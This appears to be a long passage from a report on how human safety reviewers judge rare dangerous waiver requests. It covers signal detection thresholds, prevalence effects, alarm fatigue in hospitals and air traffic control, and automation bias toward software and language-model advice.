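If a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, 1% of requests are dangerous, and both mistakes are equally bad, then β is 99 and the best criterion is 4.6/2, or about 2.3. The reviewer should then refuse only requests that look extremely alarming. The table shows the average results of this policy for 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

| A miss costs as much as | Best criterion | Dangerous requests stopped (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) |
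|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | +2.30 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 false alarms | +1.15 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 99 false alarms | 0 | 8.4 | 157 |
| 1,000 false alarms | −1.16 | 9.8 | 556 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal reviewer catches only about 10% of the dangerous requests. Careful reading then adds little, because the reviewer makes about 9.5 mistakes per 1,000 requests, compared with 10 for someone who approves everything unread. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same reviewer should catch 84%, and the review prevents about two-thirds of the harm that approving everything would cause.

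In the last row, where the stakes are very high, a reviewer with this level of skill must refuse more than half of the safe requests to stop nearly all of the dangerous ones. Moving the criterion only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, so an organisation that cannot accept this many refusals needs better sensitivity, for example from more informative applications or more expert reviewers.

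### Poor judgement or poor incentives

For any fixed weighting of misses against false alarms, the best criterion rises as danger becomes rarer. Experiments find a shift in this direction, but it is small by this standard. Going from 50% to 1% prevalence should raise the criterion by 4.6/d′, where d′ is sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 1.6, midway between the two values for the radiologists, the criterion should rise by about 2.9, but theirs rose by 0.44.

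The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a given criterion. At the normal cancer rate of 0.3%, the radiologists' clinical criterion would be the best one if missing a cancer were about 270 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. This figure is rough because the test cases were harder than usual. Whether 270 is too low depends on medicine and values, so the miss rate alone cannot show that the radiologists set their criterion wrongly.

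The consequences of a mistake may be quite different for a safety reviewer than for the public. Suppose that one in 100 wrongly approved waivers leads to an accident, and that the reviewer's employer would blame them 100 times as much for an accident as for refusing a safe request. The expected blame for a miss is then the same as for a false alarm. A reviewer who understands the danger but wants to avoid blame would do best to act as in the first row of the table and let about 90% of the dangerous requests through. If the public considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it would want the reviewer to act as in the third row.

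Real incentives may favor approval even more strongly, because an applicant whose safe flight is refused complains the same week, while an accident after a dangerous approval may happen years later, under another manager.

Some misses are mistakes no matter how a reviewer weighs misses against false alarms. Lyu and colleagues asked people to say whether coloured dots were blue. When blue dots were rare and people received feedback, they sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue. Those dots should pass almost any threshold, so these misses probably came from haste or inattention, not from a strict criterion. Early quitting is harder to classify. Reading takes time, so skipping the last appendix can be reasonable if it almost never matters, but an employer who wants it read has to allow time for it.

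Reviewers can also misjudge how common problems are, because most people estimate this from the problems they have noticed. A reviewer who misses half of the problems, and never learns of the misses, may conclude that problems are half as common as they really are and require even more evidence before flagging a problem next time.

Better incentives would probably reduce the number of rare problems that reviewers miss, but not to zero. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for targets that differed in both prevalence and reward. They found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. However, when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

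### When rare things seem to multiply

In some experiments, rarity has had the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues gradually made blue dots rarer in a long series of blue and purple dots, and people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. The effect persisted when people were warned about it or paid to resist it.

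A third experiment resembles waiver review more closely than the X-ray studies do. People decided whether written proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people started to reject innocuous ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar widening in judgements of symptoms, though the effects were small.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the contradiction, since most search experiments gave it and Levari's did not. They showed people 200 dots, half of them blue, and then 400 dots, only 10% of them blue, without announcing the change. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without it. After the change, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback and more of them blue when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both cases.

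Their explanation is that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people can notice only their own answers. As they say "blue" less often, they suspect that they have become too strict and become more lenient. With feedback, they can see their errors. When blue dots are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so they become stricter.

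A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours. People who began without feedback again widened the category, but those who had done the feedback version first did not, and seemed to keep the strict standard they had just learned. Training a new reviewer on old requests, nearly all of them safe, might have the same lasting effect.

Later results fit this account only in part. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 who received none missed about as many as when Ts were common, but made more false alarms. In other tasks, the usual shift toward more misses disappeared without feedback but did not reverse. Caruso and colleagues cite two studies with this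 result, one on road hazards and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe's *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Lyu and colleagues mention that fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback and did not change without it.

A safety office could drift towards being too lenient or too strict. If its worst requests disappear because applicants have improved, reviewers who get no feedback on their past decisions may begin to object to trivial faults. An organisation can reasonably raise its standards as its record improves, but it should do so openly, because applicants otherwise face a rule that changes without notice.

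Most offices receive some feedback, mainly from applicants who think a refusal was wrong. Reviewers who hear about their false alarms but almost never about their misses are in much the same position as the participants in Lyu's study who received feedback, whose visible errors were increasingly false alarms. If the comparison holds, these reviewers will become more reluctant to refuse. No experiment described here has tested this effect on people who judge written safety requests.

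## What people do when most alarms are false

An organisation can use software to check every request and warn a reviewer about suspicious ones. When dangerous requests are rare, most of the warnings will be false even if the software is good, and reviewers may develop alarm fatigue.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average it flags 9.5 dangerous requests and 99 safe ones, so only 9.5 of its 108.5 warnings, or about 9%, are correct. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, the formula is

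(catch rate × p) / [catch rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

The same detector gives very different results at other prevalences.

| Prevalence of dangerous requests | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

A buyer who tests the detector on a sample in which half the requests are dangerous will therefore greatly overestimate how often its warnings are correct. For half the warnings to be correct when only 1% of requests are dangerous, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1% without missing more dangerous requests. A decision not to flag a request is much more reliable than a warning, since only about one in 1,800 unflagged requests is dangerous.

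Designers usually accept false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes a "fail-safe approach", common in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. By the formula for the best criterion, the threshold in this example would be right if a miss were about 170 times as bad as a false alarm. But that calculation treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed. If each false alarm also makes people a little less likely to act on the next true one, false alarms do more harm than the designer assumed, and the threshold should be higher.

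### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Intensive-care monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or breathing looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients that month. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

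Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, because the software failed to detect heartbeats that were weak in some of its recording channels but clear in another. The percentage might have been rather different in another month. But *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites earlier research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false, so the San Francisco figure isn't unusual.

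Even correct alarms seldom required treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill if it continues. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 of them, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff therefore received roughly 300 of these alarms for each sustained, life-threatening episode.

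Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They do recount a 2010 death at a prestigious medical centre. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Prescribing software is a closer comparison to waiver review, because its alerts are written and concern a decision someone is about to make. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them, going ahead with the prescription anyway. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a Saudi hospital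 where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92%. Most said they would monitor the patient, would adjust the dose, or knew the patient had tolerated the combination before. They gave no reason in 13% of cases.

These doctors were dismissing warnings about their own prescriptions, whereas a waiver reviewer judges someone else's plan. Reviewers may therefore find it easier to accept a warning, so the override rates from medicine could overstate how often they would dismiss one.

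### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Two common explanations of alarm fatigue are overload, in which people receive too many alerts to separate the useful from the useless, and desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million software reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 software alerts about drugs.

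If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The team could not judge more than a million alerts by hand to decide which were uninformative, so they counted repeats. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts.

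For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower, so two more would be associated with about half the acceptance rate (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% reduction. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Drug alerts showed similar tendencies but were less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

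If people become desensitised to a new alert, they should respond to it most often at first and less often later. Only six new reminders had enough data to test this, and only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed the pattern. Ancker and colleagues think responses to it declined because patients who came late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may already have been tired of them before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard (2012), in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in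 alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But that survey had only 70 participants, who reported their own fatigue.

The evidence for overload has gaps too. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Overrides may also lead to repeats, rather than the other way around, because a reminder that a clinician declines is likely to come back at a later visit. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, but many of them may have been repeating their first decision. Those who had accepted it the first time overrode 52%.

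A third explanation is that people learn how often an alarm is right and respond accordingly. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) examined this in four laboratory experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. When no more than half of the alarms were right and people had no way to check them, most people left many alarms unanswered, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. The effect shrank greatly when people could look at the evidence behind an alarm, regardless of how much effort checking took. But the workload from other tasks did affect the result, which suggests that overload and learning act together.

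### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People can trust an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. In principle, missed events should reduce only reliance, and false alarms should reduce only compliance, because a false alarm gives no reason to think the system misses real events.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and three groups had an automated aid that spoke when it detected such a failure. Two of the aids were faulty. Each made 32 errors, and the students knew which kind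 of error to expect.

| Automated aid | Sensitivity (d′) for gauge failures | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (no alarm to respond to) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |

The students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than those with no aid. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but they took about four times as long as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also followed the target less accurately while the aid was silent, although its silence was always correct. The false alarms had therefore reduced both their compliance with the alarms and their reliance on the silence.

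Misses reduced only students' reliance on the aid's silence. Students whose aid missed failures kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures it missed. When the alarm did sound, they responded as quickly as students with a perfect aid. But they had good reason to keep watching, because failures were common and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A waiver reviewer whose software misses one danger in several thousand requests, and who never learns of the miss, has much less reason to keep looking.

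Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same imbalance with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, and before each picture a red or green cue signalled whether to expect it. When green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues only 75%, students ignored the green cues. When red cues were right 95% of the time, students did rely on the green ones, although these were no more accurate. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones.

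A common explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. That fits Dixon's experiment, but Wiczorek and colleagues gave participants a cue and feedback on every trial, so both kinds of error were equally visible. They suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them more cautious. If so, false warnings would also take away the time the software was supposed to save a waiver reviewer, who would no longer dare to read unflagged requests more quickly.

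The cry-wolf effect does not appear everywhere. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 497 real alerts from five air traffic control facilities, which warned controllers that two aircraft were coming too close together. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones more slowly or less often. They had often acted before the alert came.

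Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they can usually judge an alert against what they already know, as Manzey's participants could when they had access to the evidence. About half of the alerts were also true, compared with 9% in the waiver example. Reviewers who know a file well before they see its warnings might respond as the controllers did, but those who open the file because of a warning have less prior knowledge to judge it against.

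### When overriding an alarm is right

If 91% of warnings are false, a perfect reviewer will override 91% of them. A high override rate may therefore be a sign of good judgement, and we can learn as little about a reviewer from it as from a high approval rate.

A reviewer who overrode warnings at the Saudi doctors' rate of 92% would act on about 8.7 of the 108.5 warnings in the example. If the reviewer chooses perfectly, all 8.7 are dangerous requests, and the catch rate for the whole queue is 87%. If the reviewer chooses at random, fewer than one of them is dangerous, and the catch rate is about 8%. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to check which of the overridden warnings were true.

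In many medical studies, pharmacists or doctors have tried to judge whether a sample of alert overrides were appropriate by comparing each with the patient's record and the guidelines. The results Poly and colleagues list vary greatly with the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
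| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–84% |

Doctors are therefore usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, and much of what looks like fatigue there is a sensible response to poor alerts. Many overrides of kidney and interaction alerts, however, are not justified. The true shares of justified overrides may also be lower than the table suggests, because the judges often accepted "will monitor" as a good reason. Poly and colleagues point out that there was no confirmation that the doctors then monitored the patient.

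Some of the overridden alerts were certainly true. One intensive-care study in the review found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, if judges were more likely to call an override inappropriate when the record showed that the patient had been harmed. Overriding allergy alerts seems to cause less harm. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study of what happened to patients after such overrides, and harm was infrequent.

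These findings don't show that false alerts caused doctors to miss true ones, since a doctor might have overridden the same true alert if it had been the only one that day. A study by Miller and colleagues (2011), described by Ancker and colleagues, comes closest to testing this. Experts reviewed overridden alerts about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, and identified which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is a correlation, and patients who trigger many alerts may be harder to treat in other ways. Dixon's experiment, which assigned aids to participants at random, found that false alarms did reduce responses to true ones, but only from about 96% with a perfect aid to 93%, a much smaller effect than the delay they caused.

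False alarms therefore probably cause people to miss some true ones, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. The number probably depends on how easily people can check an alarm and how much other work they have.

### A warning on every request

Every waiver request asks to depart from a safety requirement, so software that flags departures will flag every request. Its catch rate and its false-alarm rate will both be 100%. If 1% of requests are dangerous, 1% of its warnings will be correct. The reviewer already knew that one request in 100 was dangerous, so the flag adds no information and ignoring it is sensible. Because every file is flagged, the software also can't show the reviewer which files need less attention.

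The routine warning can still do harm if more informative warnings look just like it. If the software also reports missing battery tests in the same yellow box, a reviewer who has learned to click past the box may click past the battery warning too. Renewals could make this worse, because an operator who applies for the same flight every year will set off the same warnings each time, including those an earlier reviewer investigated and dismissed.

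A warning is useful to the extent that it appears more often on dangerous requests than on safe ones. A warning that appears on 60% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones would miss far more danger than the detector with the 95% catch rate, but when it appeared, the chance of danger would rise from 1% to about 17%, instead of 9%. An organisation could calculate this probability for each type of warning to decide which ones should interrupt the reviewer. It could use seeded test cases to measure how often each warning appears on dangerous requests.

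Unlike many people in alarm experiments, waiver reviewers can usually find the evidence behind a warning in the file. When the queue moves fast, though, they may not have time to look it up and will often have to decide from the warning alone.

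## Deferring to automated advice

Software that screens waiver requests can flag suspicious ones, summarise a file, assess the risks and recommend a decision. A reviewer with little time may simply adopt the recommendation.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the automated aid gives no warning and the person misses the problem. In an error of commission, the aid gives wrong advice and the person follows it, either without checking or despite evidence against it. Suppose a request for flight approval includes a report of a failed battery test. A reviewer makes an error of omission by never opening the report because the software flagged nothing, or an error of commission by approving the flight because the software recommended it. Wrong advice can also hurt the applicant if the software recommends refusing a safe flight and the reviewer agrees.

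### The simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes how the experiment worked in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events,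 the aid was right on 88, silent on six and wrong on six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 65% followed the aid | No advice to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The 3% miss rate looks better than the unaided group's 82% on ordinary events partly because any response counted on the six silent events, even the wrong button, since it showed that the student had noticed something. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain why one missed 41% and the other 3%.

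If all mistakes are equally bad, the aid helped overall. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. But if a mistake on one of the 12 failures does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. The ratio could easily be higher in waiver review, because the software's worst failures are the dangerous requests it lets through. A supplier who reports only that reviewers make fewer mistakes with its product leaves out the most important figure, which is how often they make mistakes when the product fails.

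The students followed the aid even though they guessed, on average, that it was right only about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). But they gave these answers after the flights, so some may just have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

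In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka suggested that people defer to automated advice because they like to save mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, and tend to obey authority, which they may attribute to a computer.

### What gets less attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people come to assume nothing is wrong when an automated aid reports nothing. Forty people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They had to catch any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed the same for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

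After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed.

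The second result shows that people stop checking a reliable aid only when they also have something else to do. A waiver reviewer has the next file waiting, so software that clears most requests without trouble may produce the same neglect. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulator made people divide their attention from second to second, whereas a reviewer can finish one file before starting another. A reviewer with two files a day and no other duties might resemble the people who only monitored.

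Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained findings like these in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. If the machine then misses a problem, the person misses it too. If it gives wrong advice, the person may not look for contradicting evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

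A log of which attachments a reviewer opened would help distinguish these last two possibilities. Making reviewers open more attachments won't help someone who opened the report of the failed battery test and still followed the software.

The review also concludes that experts are susceptible, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Practice probably fails because people who trust an aid that is nearly always right usually get the right answer, which reinforces their trust. Reviewers can agree with such an aid many times without learning how to disagree with it.

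Aviation Today describes a test in which professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides a warning message. The pilots then received a false fire warning, and virtually all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Reviewers may therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell an employer that they check the software's advice.

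Skitka's results on training are a little more encouraging than the review's. In a second experiment, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. They explained automation bias and both kinds of error to a third group, and told them to check every instruction.

| Training | Errors of commission (of 6 possible) |
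|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced errors of commission by about a third, but students who received it still followed the aid in more than 40% of the cases where it was wrong. The order to check, the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and a second crew member made no reliable difference. Nothing the researchers tried reduced errors of omission. This pattern makes sense if attention is the cause, because a trained person can become suspicious of wrong advice but has nothing to prompt suspicion when the aid gives no advice.

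### What people lose when machines take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers who regard operators as unreliable, she wrote, automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. Operators then have to watch the system for faults and take over when it fails.

People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge, relying on Mackworth's experiments, called it impossible to pay attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. That claim is stronger than later research supports. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

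Taking over is harder still, because an operator does it when something has already gone wrong and so needs more skill than usual, after months of watching with little chance to practise. Knowledge fades as manual skill does, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire.

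A safety office could lose expertise in the same way. An analyst who has read a thousand safety cases in full may notice that an AI-written summary omits the battery's performance in the cold, but a successor who has read only summaries may not. If the software also handles the easy requests, the successor will have to start with the hard ones.

Bainbridge offered an argument and some examples, but did not measure how fast skills decline. The studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they do not show that experienced operators lose their skill by only monitoring. Much of her concern was also about speed, since a plant operator may have only minutes to understand a failure. A reviewer who distrusts a summary can spend an afternoon reading the original, although that would not make up for years of missing experience.

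Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no good way to decide which of its decisions to accept. The human can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". For waivers, the task is probably not quite impossible, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never have found a flaw on page 212 can still turn to that page and check for it when the software reports it. This works only when the software gives reasons that a person can follow, and Bainbridge accepted that computers might have to use slower or less efficient methods to provide them. Checking reported flaws also doesn't help reviewers find the ones that the software doesn't report.

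### Doctors and a chatbot's mistakes

Diagnosing a patient, like deciding on a waiver, requires weighing written evidence, whereas a gauge in the red zone needs no interpretation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a summer 2025 experiment on whether doctors defer to a language model. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

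Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given corrupted advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was around 40 points. This rough estimate suggests that the course did not make these doctors very resistant to wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken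 it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. This is a serious objection to the trial's title. To show a bias towards automation, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors.

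Older research supports the objection. Skitka cites work by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. People evidently relax when they share a task with other people too. The simulated flights compared students who had an automated aid with students who had none, so they show that having the aid made people miss more. They don't show that a human helper with the same failings would have done less damage.

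A reviewer may trust a bad summary because software wrote it or because it sounds right. The effect on the catch rate is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers defer to computers in particular, an organisation could have a junior colleague write the summaries instead. That would change little if reviewers accept plausible text from anyone, and the applicant's own safety case would then be just as misleading as the software's advice.

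Evidence from ordinary work with documents is still thin. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions, in which junior doctors edited summaries of each patient's stay. They changed a smaller share of the text when AI had written the draft, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in those summaries. The junior doctors may have trusted the polished prose, and the AI's errors may also have been harder to spot. These explanations are difficult to separate without knowing how many errors each draft contained.

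Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Researchers have begun testing ways to counter this deference, including a behavioural nudge in a trial with 72 physicians (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### When not checking is reasonable

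Some of what experimenters call bias may be good sense, like not recalculating every sum that a calculator produces. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a signal does not prove that an observer was complacent. Someone who has to watch several instruments must look away from each of them some of the time, so even an ideal observer will miss an event on one while looking at another. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often a person should have looked and find that the person looked less often than that. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that it is usual "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

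*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring improved over time, while complacency should have made it worse. The model also implies that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, which can't be true in general because an aid that never failed would need no monitoring.

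For a waiver reviewer with software that has flagged nothing, the calculation is simpler. Reading the file is worthwhile if

(chance that the request is dangerous) × (chance that reading reveals the danger) × (cost of a miss) > cost of reading

With the detector from the previous section's example, about one unflagged request in 1,800 is dangerous. Suppose a careful reader would catch 84% of these and needs an hour per file. The reader must spend about 2,100 hours, more than a working year, to catch one dangerous request. If one in 100 wrongly approved waivers leads to an accident, preventing one accident takes about 210,000 hours, which costs $21 million at $100 an hour.

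Reading the file may be worth that expense when a flight could kill several people, but almost certainly isn't when the flight is over an empty field. The true cost is probably higher, because the reviewer will also refuse some safe requests and may have trouble finding the dangers that the software missed. If the software is this good, a sensible reviewer will leave many low-risk files unread.

Relying on an automated aid is justified when reviewers know how often it is right in cases like the present one, but most know only that they have not noticed it being wrong. One safe outcome is very little evidence about risk. Aerossurance describes a British railway crew who walked back from a work site in 2015 without stopping the trains. Nothing happened, so after lunch they walked the same way again and had a near miss.

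A good record with waiver software is only slightly more informative. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, someone would have to see it catch 59 dangerous requests in a row. If 1% of requests are dangerous, that takes about 5,900 requests, or 13 years of work for an analyst who handles 450 a year. The analyst would also need to know which 59 were dangerous. Seeded test cases could provide the same evidence in weeks.

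Reasonable reliance should also bring some benefit, such as better work on another task. But in the simulated flights, the aided students followed the moving target no better than the unaided ones, found the experiment just as difficult and tried just as hard. The unaided students had time to watch the gauges, so the aided ones probably did too. The aided students' errors therefore look more like bias than a sensible way to save effort, although they were flying for course credit and had little to lose. They were also told that the gauges were always accurate, so a student who saw the aid and a gauge disagree had no good reason to believe the aid.

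The doctors' errors are easier to defend. Half of the cases in the corrupted group contained planted mistakes, probably far more than the doctors had reason to expect from ChatGPT. With only about 12 minutes per case, it may have been reasonable for them to trust a tool that is usually right. A fairer test of a waiver reviewer would include wrong advice about as rarely as the real software gives it, and would put the evidence against that advice where a careful reader should find it.

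### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on automation too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a system that performs better than one's own judgement, often after seeing it make a mistake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual control. She also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

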